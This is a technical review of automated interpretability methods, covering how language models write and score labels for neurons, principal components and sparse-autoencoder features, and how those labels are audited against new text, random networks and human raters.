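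They solved this by generating many labels and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. The average best score rises quickly with the first few extra labels and then more slowly, following a power law. To improve the labels produced by each attempt, they took the best of 50 labels for each end of the activation ranges of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write similar ones. With 50 attempts, the fine-tuned model did as well as they estimated the original would do with 150. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the fine-tuned model's labels, and it scored higher still.

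This method needs a cheap simulator, so Choi and colleagues also trained one. It reads the label and a passage and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token, without the long list of placeholders. The whole process, with 25 candidate labels for each end, cost about $0.046 per neuron. At that rate, labelling the 14,336 components of one Llama-3.1-8B layer would cost about $660. However, the models were trained only on neurons and might do worse on components, which combine many neurons.

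Choi and colleagues compared these labels with labels that a team member wrote for 100 neurons. The team member could check each attempt against the simulator and revise it.

| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated labels scored higher with both simulators, but the choice of simulator affected the scores far more than the source of the labels did. Scores from different simulators aren't comparable, so the improvement over OpenAI's average of 0.151 is hard to interpret. The two studies also used different subject models, and 20 of Choi and colleagues' 25 scoring passages were top-activating.

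A trained simulator may also learn patterns unrelated to the label's meaning, such as that neurons are rarely active on "the". *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a control for this, a copy of the scoring model trained with every label left blank. Any correlation the copy achieves can't come from the labels, so it is a more meaningful baseline than zero.

Choosing the best of many labels can also inflate scores, because one may fit the scoring passages by luck. Choi and colleagues checked 100 neurons on new passages, and the scores changed by only 0.04 on average. The risk is greater with fewer passages, so it makes sense to choose the label on one set of passages and report its score on another.

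Other systems give the explainer more to do. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that directs two others, one that finds SAE features and one that labels them, in a loop of testing and refinement. The hackathon program attempted something close to this with gpt-3.5-turbo.

### How to write the prompt

Advice on prompts is less settled than the rest of the method, and some of it depends on which explainer is used. Lee and colleagues tested five ways of presenting the same passages from GPT-2 XL, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. The table gives average simulation scores for randomly chosen neurons.

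| Presentation | Tokens per prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo as explainer | GPT-4 as explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's list of tokens and activations | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Plain text with the most active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets and list with activation values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

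All four alternatives scored higher than OpenAI's list with gpt-3.5-turbo, but the differences with GPT-4 were not statistically significant. This is probably because a column of numbers makes the text hard to follow, especially for the weaker model. Choi and colleagues also got higher scores with GPT-4o-mini by marking active tokens in ordinary text. The shorter formats are a sensible default because they cost less than half as much and don't seem to lower the scores of stronger explainers.

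Plain highlighting doesn't show the sign of a token's score on a component. If a prompt highlights the tokens with the largest absolute scores, the explainer can't tell which end of the component each token belongs to. Each end needs its own prompt or its own kind of marking.

Asking the explainer to reason step by step hasn't clearly helped. Paulo and colleagues found no significant improvement with Llama 3.1 70B, while Choi and colleagues found lower scores with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the 25 or 50 candidate labels became too similar. Both results are from 2024 and may not apply to newer models trained to reason.

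The two studies also found different effects from adding examples, but they tested different kinds of examples. Paulo and colleagues got slightly higher scores by showing the explainer more passages from the feature it had to label. Choi and colleagues varied the number of solved examples from other neurons and found that one worked better than several.

Since May 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring labelled neurons and features, has offered a version of OpenAI's original prompt with instructions to write shorter labels without padding such as "phrases related to". A later Neuronpedia prompt has few instructions and no long list of examples, and relies on a stronger explainer to infer the task.

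### Labels for what a direction does

All the labels so far describe the text that makes a direction active, so they can miss what the direction does in the model. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron makes the model start the next word with a capital letter or counts sentences.

Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. They could not find a simple description of the text that activates it, but its effect was easier to describe because the explainer only had to identify a pattern in the model's output.

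Researchers commonly collect evidence about a direction's effects in two ways. One is to increase the direction's activation while the model runs and record which next tokens become more likely. The other uses only the weights. If v is a component of the post-activation vector, raising its score by t changes the layer's output by t·W_down v. Multiplying this change by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token predictions gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. The component directly promotes the tokens with the largest numbers. This second method is quick, but it leaves out what later layers do with the component.

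The explainer then receives those tokens, either instead of passages or alongside them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's prompt on Neuronpedia includes the tokens. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and the continuations it contributes to. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested how well labels predict both activations and effects. Combining one method based on activating text with two based on effects gave the best results on both tests. The effect-based labels were often more abstract versions of the labels based on activating text, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither conveyed alone.

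Scoring these labels requires a different test, in which Paulo and colleagues had the subject model write text with and without a boost to the feature. They then measured how much more probable another model found the label after reading the boosted text than after reading the unboosted text. They compared features at the same strength of boost, because a strong enough boost can make a model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe whatever the feature means. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test on average, so some directions that seem meaningless from their activating text may have a describable effect.

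A principal component can have accurate labels for the text it responds to and still have no effect on the model. Suppose two neurons have the same output vector w, and PCA of their activations returns (1, −1)/√2 as PC2. The first neuron responds to legal text and the second to references to the 1980s, so both ends of PC2 can be labelled accurately. But raising the score on PC2 both adds w/√2 to the layer's output and subtracts w/√2 from it, so the output doesn't change. In such cases the length of W_down v is zero, and computing it for every component before paying for labels takes almost no time.

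## Scoring experiments that compare components with other directions

In July 2023, Hoagy Cunningham ran PCA on a feed-forward layer, had GPT-4 label the components, and compared the labels' scores with those for neurons, random directions, ICA directions and SAE features. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether PCA and automatic labelling work together. Cunningham called the results preliminary, and they come from one layer of one very small model.

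### The first thirty components

The subject model was Pythia-70M, which has six blocks and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Cunningham used layer 1, the second layer, counting from 0. PCA used about a million activation vectors and ICA about 65,000. The SAE had 2,048 features, as many as the layer has neurons. For each method, Cunningham scored between 40 and 150 directions with the protocol described above.

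The SAE features scored higher on average than neurons or random directions, while neither PCA nor ICA beat the neurons. The first 30 or so principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but later ones did not score noticeably better than neurons.

Cunningham scored components in order, starting with PC1, which favours PCA. The first 30 components are only 1.5% of the layer's 2,048, so a random sample of 150 would contain about two of them. The order of neurons and SAE features is arbitrary, so the first 150 of those are about as good as a random sample. If Cunningham scored 150 components and the first 30 averaged 0.2 higher than neurons, the other 120 would have to average 0.05 lower than neurons for the two overall averages to be equal. A typical component could therefore be slightly harder to label than a typical neuron. The experiment provides no evidence on the 1,900 or so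 components after the 150th.

The scores probably fall after component 30 because GPT-4 couldn't describe the later components well, rather than because of sampling error. If the eigenvalues fell as k^(−1.2), roughly as Jha and Reagen found in larger models, a million tokens would be enough to estimate component 30 to within about 1.5 degrees of mixing with its neighbour. The later components that Cunningham scored were therefore probably real directions of variation.

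### Features with a threshold

An SAE feature has an advantage that a principal component lacks. Its strength is

f = max(0, d·a + b)

where d is the feature's direction and b is a learned offset, which was almost always negative. The feature is therefore zero unless the activation vector points strongly along d. If d·a has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, follows a bell curve, and b = −2, the feature is active on only 2.3% of tokens. The threshold hides all the moderate values that a label would otherwise have to explain, whereas a component is active to some degree on nearly every token.

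Cunningham tested whether the SAE's negative offset, which acts as a threshold, accounted for its lead. Without the offset, the SAE directions still seemed to score significantly higher than neurons and random directions, although they became nearly useless for predicting variation in random fragments. Giving neurons and random directions a proportionate negative offset raised their scores slightly at most. So the SAE's directions themselves seem to be better, and the threshold helps with weak activations. These tests didn't include principal components with a threshold.

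In their September 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues allowed only K components to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active features in an SAE for the same layer. This closed only a small part of the gap between PCA and the SAE. They ran the test on the residual stream, so the result is indirect evidence about feed-forward layers, but it makes the threshold unlikely to explain most of the difference.

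Another difference in treatment puts the SAE at a disadvantage. The random fragments had to contain some variation in the direction's activation. Almost any fragment meets this requirement for a component, but for a feature that is usually zero, only fragments with at least one token that activates it qualify. This makes the feature's random fragments harder to tell apart from its top ones.

The more serious limitation is the experiment's narrow scope. It used the first SAE that Cunningham had tested on a feed-forward layer in this way, with a single setting of the sparsity penalty. The published 95% confidence intervals describe variation among the directions scored, not how the results might change with another SAE, another layer or a larger model.

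### Labels that only separate one text from another

In the same July experiment, SAE features in the residual stream after layer 2 did no better on average than the stream's own coordinates on top-and-random scoring. Puzzlingly, the SAE features did better on both the top fragments and the random fragments when Cunningham scored them separately.

The combined score rewarded labels that only distinguish one text from another, as in the earlier example of a passage full of numbers. A few of the highest-scoring residual-stream directions stayed active throughout such passages, and GPT-4 gave them labels like "numeric values, sequences, and lists".

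The size of this effect can be calculated for a simulator that predicts one value for every token in the top fragments and a lower value for every token in the random ones. With equal numbers of tokens from the two groups, the score is √B, where B is the share of the direction's variance that lies between the groups rather than within them.

For a direction that stays high throughout its top fragments, B might be 80%. For a sparse feature with strength 1 on one in 20 tokens of its top fragments and 0 everywhere else, B is 2.6%. The table also includes a better label for the sparse feature, which lets the simulator find half of the active tokens with no false alarms. Constant predictions are counted in the table as having zero correlation.

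| Direction and label | Top-and-random score | Top fragments only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent direction, label only identifies the kind of text | 0.89 | 0 |
| Sparse feature, label only identifies the kind of text | 0.16 | 0 |
| Sparse feature, label finds half the active tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The persistent direction has the higher combined score even though its label explains nothing within a passage. Top-and-random scores are therefore not comparable between directions that differ in persistence.

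This effect matters for the 30 good components. The leading components are the most likely to benefit from it, because anything that shifts activations on every token of a passage, such as the passage's language or whether it is code, can add a lot of variance.

Scoring on random fragments alone avoids the problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that every method in the residual stream scored much lower under this scoring, but SAE features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. Small random samples tend to miss the strong activations of sparse directions, so the SAE's lead is harder to dismiss.

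In July the residual stream's coordinates scored much better than random directions, but in September Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable. This may be because the results depend on how the scoring handles negative activations, which the September paper replaced with zeros for both the coordinates and the random directions. Since closely related experiments can disagree this much, small differences in average score are weak evidence that one kind of direction is more interpretable than another.

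### The September results for feed-forward layers

Most of the September paper is about the residual stream, where the SAE features scored far higher than principal components in the early layers. ICA matched the SAE features by layer 4, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the baselines. Overall, ICA was the best alternative to the SAE features.

Cunningham and colleagues also scored SAE features from every feed-forward layer, using as many features as neurons and a sparsity penalty about a third of the one used in July. They call the result a "mixed success". Many of the features were more interpretable than neurons, which agrees with the July result, but many others, mostly in the middle and later layers, never activated.

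Many features died even with the sparsity penalty set to zero, so the penalty can't be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity, which leaves much of the hidden vector's space unused, so a feature can get stuck pointing in a direction that activations rarely take. More features survived when the SAE used separate weights to detect a feature and to reconstruct the activation from it.

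Because the protocol skips directions that are rarely active, the SAE's average excludes dead features, while PCA's average includes practically every principal component. A layer with few remaining SAE features could therefore have a good average even if their labels covered little of the layer's activity.

In Pythia-70M, SAEs of different sizes had similar average scores, including SAEs with fewer features than the activation vector has dimensions. The SAEs' advantage over PCA therefore can't come only from having more directions than PCA could return. Sparse training seems to find directions that are easier to describe.

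### Whether neurons needed replacing

In July's feed-forward experiment, PCA did not beat the neuron baseline. Evidence since then has been more favourable to neurons, which makes them a harder baseline for PCA to beat.

*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared several sets of directions that researchers had used for labelling. It measured how accurately single directions in GPT-2 Medium could detect a dozen linguistic properties, such as whether a token is a plural noun or the direct object of a verb. Feed-forward neurons were the most accurate. The properties came from a fixed list, so the result doesn't show that neurons are easy to label without such a list.

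In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many units a model needs for a particular task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B incomplete sentences like "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then replaced the activations of all but a small set of units with their averages and measured how much of the preference remained. With the best method for choosing units, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons preserved almost all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy. SAE features had done slightly better under an older selection method, so part of the earlier case against neurons came from how the units were chosen.

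When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the layers' outputs instead of the neurons, the circuits had to be about 100 times as large. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in its layer, as is a principal component of the hidden vector. PCA fits its weights to the data, whereas the output's coordinates are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same factor for principal components. Still, the result shows that mixing neurons can make a simple mechanism look complicated. They got similar results in Gemma 2. All this evidence is about how few neurons a task needs, though, and a neuron can be essential to a task without having a good label.

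Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what learned features add to neurons. They studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Across 13 public transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the read and write directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, these near-copies made up 37% of the features and 83% of all feature activations. Early layers had far fewer near-copies.

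They conclude that only neuron-like features reappear when a transcoder is trained again from a different random start. Their counts support a weaker claim:

| Features in the transcoder | Reappear in a second run | Neuron-like share of those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

In the largest transcoder, about half of the repeatable features don't match any single neuron. These may be real combinations of neurons, which a method like PCA would need to find.

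The paper also compares the interpretability of neurons and transcoder features by testing how well a judge can tell one direction's activating passages from another's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with each neuron's positive and negative sides treated separately, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations but noticeably worse on passages from the whole activation range. Neurons also missed fine-grained concepts when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for directions that detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. In its top passage, the best transcoder feature activated on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

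Yet those neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it very well, with an average AUC of 0.988. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A direction can therefore detect a concept very accurately in a test set without being about that concept. The same caution applies to a principal component that separates two kinds of text.

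### How clean the neurons are

The strongest claim for neurons is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. About 2% to 4% of poles remain unexplained. In the smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, again counting only strong activations.

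Scores also depend on the explainer's skill. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr". GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have listed three unrelated topics. Some neurons and components may have scored low that year because the explainer missed the pattern, so the July 2023 ranking of neurons, components and SAE features might not hold with a modern explainer.

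Tigges and colleagues tested modern labels on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward neurons on each token. Research agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote its description. A judge given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This is the easier kind of test, because the comparison was with random text and a label only had to separate one text from another. Their simulation test is more convincing. They switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

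They also silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. It is less clear how far this applies to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. So weak activations in an ordinary dense model can't simply be ignored, and following everything a model does on one token means reading more neurons as models grow.

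In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps with labelling, because one description of a neuron's output can be valid well beyond the neuron's own layer. They also found that neurons in open-weight models usually detect harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

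### What a mixture of neurons can add

If single neurons have clear meanings, a component inherits the meanings of every neuron with a sizeable weight in it. The output of PCA is enough to work out how closely a component follows each neuron. The correlation between neuron j and a component v with eigenvalue λ is

v_j √λ / σ_j

where v_j is the neuron's weight and σ_j its standard deviation. In the earlier example of two neurons with variance 2 and covariance 1, each neuron has a correlation of 0.87 with PC1 and 0.5 in absolute value with PC2. A label that describes one of the neurons perfectly would therefore score at most 0.87 on PC1 if its predictions simply match that neuron.

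When a component's largest correlation with any neuron is close to 1, the component is nearly a copy of that neuron, and labelling the neuron is simpler. When every correlation is low, the component may be an arbitrary mixture of neurons, or it may capture something they share. Suppose 100 neurons each have variance 1. If they are all uncorrelated, a direction that weights them equally has 1% of the variance and a correlation of 0.1 with each. This direction is an arbitrary mixture, and its label would have to list 100 topics. But if every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the same direction is PC1, with 10.9% of the variance and a correlation of 0.33 with each neuron. The neurons then share something, perhaps that they are all more active in French text, and a label for PC1 could describe it when no label for a single neuron would.

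This is the best remaining argument for labelling components, and it fits the July 2023 result, where only the leading components were easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap provide some support for looking at groups of neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. However, PCA groups neurons by how they vary together over a whole corpus, and the neurons behind one fact may have little effect on the components.

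Mixing also brings back the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. For example, a component might give equal weight to 2,048 neurons, on a token where one neuron is 10 above its average and the others are each about 0.2 above or below theirs, independently. The weak deviations add up to about 0.2 × √2,047, or 9, before the common weight is applied, so they affect the component's score almost as much as the strong neuron does. Setting weak activations to zero before running PCA would reduce this, but the analysis would then be of a simplified version of the layer.

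In gated layers, a neuron's positive and negative activations may have unrelated meanings. PCA treats them as opposite ends of one scale, so a component that includes the neuron has one meaning at its positive end and the other at its negative end. Recording positive and negative activations as two separate non-negative numbers would avoid this, but would double the number of variables.

Researchers can also keep the direction and improve the label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that splits a neuron's activating text into distinct meanings, describes each one, and revises the descriptions using the neuron's activations. Its experiments cover neurons in three open models. A component such as PC1 in the two-feature example, which responds to legal text and to references to the 1980s, also needs a label that describes each meaning separately.

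## Tests of the labels: new text, human raters and random networks

The pipeline that writes a label usually also selects the passages used to score it, so the score may not reflect mistakes that would show up on other text. The main independent audits cover neurons and SAE features rather than principal components, but most of their methods also apply to principal components.

### Labels on new text

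Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited GPT-4's labels for the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. They started from the labels that looked best, about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. These belong to the top 0.6% of the model's neurons. They picked 300 of them at random and tested each label in two ways:

- GPT-3.5-turbo listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. Precision is the share of these on which the neuron activated.
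- A search through a large corpus found text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether that text fitted the label. Recall is the share that did.

They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and dropped the wrong and ambiguous ones.

On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, meaning that a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the phrases its label covered, and half of the text that activated it didn't fit the label. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels were informative.

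The audit counted any activation above zero as active. This probably lowers recall, since weak activations are the hardest to describe, but it makes high precision easier to reach. F1 correlated at only −0.1 with the original simulation scores, but all 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely.

Some of the wrong labels were close to correct. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron activated about as strongly on words for big changes. At least 6 of 100 labels that Huang and colleagues inspected left out an opposite in this way. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days without "on" before them. In most cases, however, the text that the label left out was unrelated to it and formed a coherent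 concept of its own, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

A label with errors like these can still get a high simulation score because the scoring uses so little text. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used five top excerpts and five random ones, and the top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score nearly every time.

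Vague wording makes labels harder to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Labels would be easier to check if the explainer had to state what each one excludes.

This audit needs a cut-off for when a component counts as "active". If any positive score counts in the earlier example, where one feature responds to legal text and the other to references to the 1980s, the label "court cases from the 1980s" for PC1 has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/19, so the audit would flag it. The label "legal text" for PC2 has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so it would pass easily, even though PC2 is 63 degrees from the legal feature.

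Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on groups of neurons to detect the concept in a label. F1 reached 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to it, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Evidently, a weighted combination of neurons can detect a concept fairly well even if nobody chose the neurons for it. Components are also weighted combinations, but PCA doesn't fit their weights to any concept, so a component that detects one by itself is somewhat stronger evidence than a trained classifier that does.

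Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an image model in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They generated new images from the labels of neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer and measured how often each neuron responded strongly. The neurons did so 45% to 58% of the time with labels from earlier methods, and about 86% of the time with the paper's own labels. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the paper's method uses the same test to discard bad labels.

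### How much the choice of passages matters

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores can change a lot even between passages from one corpus. They labelled SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means one of a feature's scores doesn't help predict another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

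| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The low values for a change of corpus are partly to be expected, because a feature for legal text may hardly appear in computer code. This explanation does not apply to two random draws from the same corpus, yet under simulation scoring, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as chance would produce.

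Averages were much more stable, with the mean detection score in Pythia-160M ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. A comparison between 100 components and 100 neurons is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that one particular component has a good label. Supporting such a claim requires several independent draws of passages, each scored separately. The table doesn't show that the labels themselves were random, because intraclass correlations are also low whenever features differ little in true quality.

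Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels from different runs stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed substantially, so comparing the wording of labels cannot replace testing them.

### Which metrics notice a wrong label

A metric's score should fall when a label gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe two tests of this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took neurons whose correct concept they knew or could approximate from annotated data, and marked every input that contains the concept. In one test they deleted half of the marks at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other they added marks at random until there were twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons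 that match a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table covers two of these and four that failed, and shows how often each metric's score fell for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known functions, where 1 means every correct label outscored every incorrect one.

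| Metric | Label too narrow | Label too broad | Ranking of correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Most of the comparisons between components and other directions use top-and-random scoring, so its failure matters. It fails for the same reason as in the example of the years. Suppose a neuron activates on 0.2% of inputs, and a label covers those inputs plus an equal number of irrelevant ones. With 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, as Oikarinen and colleagues used, the random inputs include an irrelevant match only about 5% of the time, so the score usually stays at 1. The correlation over all inputs would be 0.71.

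Uniform sampling is inefficient for a sparse neuron, which is inactive on nearly all text, but less so for a component, whose scores vary on almost every token. Correlation also suits components because it handles negative values and needs no cut-off, unlike F1 and intersection over union. To save money, one could keep top-and-random sampling and weight each passage by how common its kind is in the corpus before computing the correlation. This would estimate the correlation under uniform sampling, though the estimate would be noisy with only a few random passages.

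A sound metric can still give misleading scores if the way the test items are built reveals the answers. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for SAE features in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that 91% of the activating passages for 500 random features have their strongest token exactly in the centre. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same items. The marks in this comparison are reconstructed because the stored results don't include them.

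OpenAI's original data have a similar weakness. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting "active" for every token in the five top excerpts and "inactive" everywhere else gives a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones, so it can't have used this rule. But the comparison shows that a simulation can get most of a pooled score without getting individual tokens right.

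The paper found no proof that these shortcuts change which features rank highest, and its control gave encouraging results. It cut passages from ordinary web text at random points and scored 49 features with their real labels and with labels shuffled between features. A commercial scoring model got 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Shuffling requires almost nothing beyond the scoring calls, and any score that remains after it can't come from the labels.

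### Random networks

A label can also be accurate and still describe nothing that the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a copy with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
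- a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word looked different each time

Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing, scored by AUC. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

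In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature activated on the word "papers", and its label correctly described that word. Every token has its own embedding, and layers with random weights pass on much of that information, so an SAE can find a direction for a common word even if the model has not been trained. The label describes the text and the tokenizer rather than anything the model learned. The control's scores collapsed because it removes this token information.

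PCA should have the same problem, probably more predictably. Suppose an untrained model gives each token a random vector of length 1, with the vectors nearly perpendicular to each other. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and the next most common token 3%, the variance along their vectors is about 0.048 and 0.029, and PC1 would lie about 5 degrees from the vector for "the". An explainer would label PC1 correctly and the label would score very well, but the component would reflect only word frequency. Comparison with an untrained model is therefore especially important for good labels on a trained model's first few components, since leading components favour frequent patterns.

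Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't establish that SAEs have found learned features in trained models. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find them. To explain their result, they suggest that random layers may preserve superposition already present in the token embeddings, or may make their inputs look sparser. Toy experiments gave some support to both explanations.

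They also found that trained and random models differ in how widely a feature's activation is spread across tokens. They measured this by computing the entropy of the activation over distinct tokens in the passages that most activated the feature. The entropy is 0 if one token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. It rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had many features that were active on varied tokens and still had accurate labels. A component whose label passes the tests is therefore better evidence of learning if it responds to many different tokens than if it responds to a single word.

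The choice of metric may have contributed to the overlap. AUC often fails to penalise broad labels, and some labels for random models were extremely broad. For a feature that activated on the fragment "lat", as in "Dovlatov" and "latimes", the explainer wrote a label that began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with annotations on two sets of images, and some of its metrics fell sharply when untrained SAEs or random activations replaced trained SAEs. This is only a partial answer, because that distinction is easier than telling a trained network from an untrained one, and because the metrics require annotations that open-ended labelling is supposed to make unnecessary.

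Even in a trained model, nearly random directions can get good scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random vector. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

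This seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose random directions scored much worse than SAE features, but the two baselines differed. The restricted SAEs still learned something, such as when each feature should activate, and the one for Gemma had 73,728 features with which to reconstruct activations. Cunningham and colleagues' random directions had neither advantage. A random baseline is more informative when it has the same thresholds, passages and number of attempts as the directions it is compared with.

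### Human raters

Human raters could in principle settle whether a label is right, but most studies show them only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. This measures only recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead asked raters to mark which images contained the concept named in a label, then used their answers to estimate how strongly the concept correlates with the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. They studied the vision models ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, so their results are indirect evidence about language models.

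Rating every image would have cost about $600 for a single pair of neuron and label. With uniform random samples of images and simpler ways of combining the ratings, equally accurate results for 1,000 pairs would have cost about $108,000. The actual cost was $720. Most of the saving came from sampling images more often if they mattered more to the estimate, and correcting for the uneven sampling. Each pair needed two ratings of 90 images.

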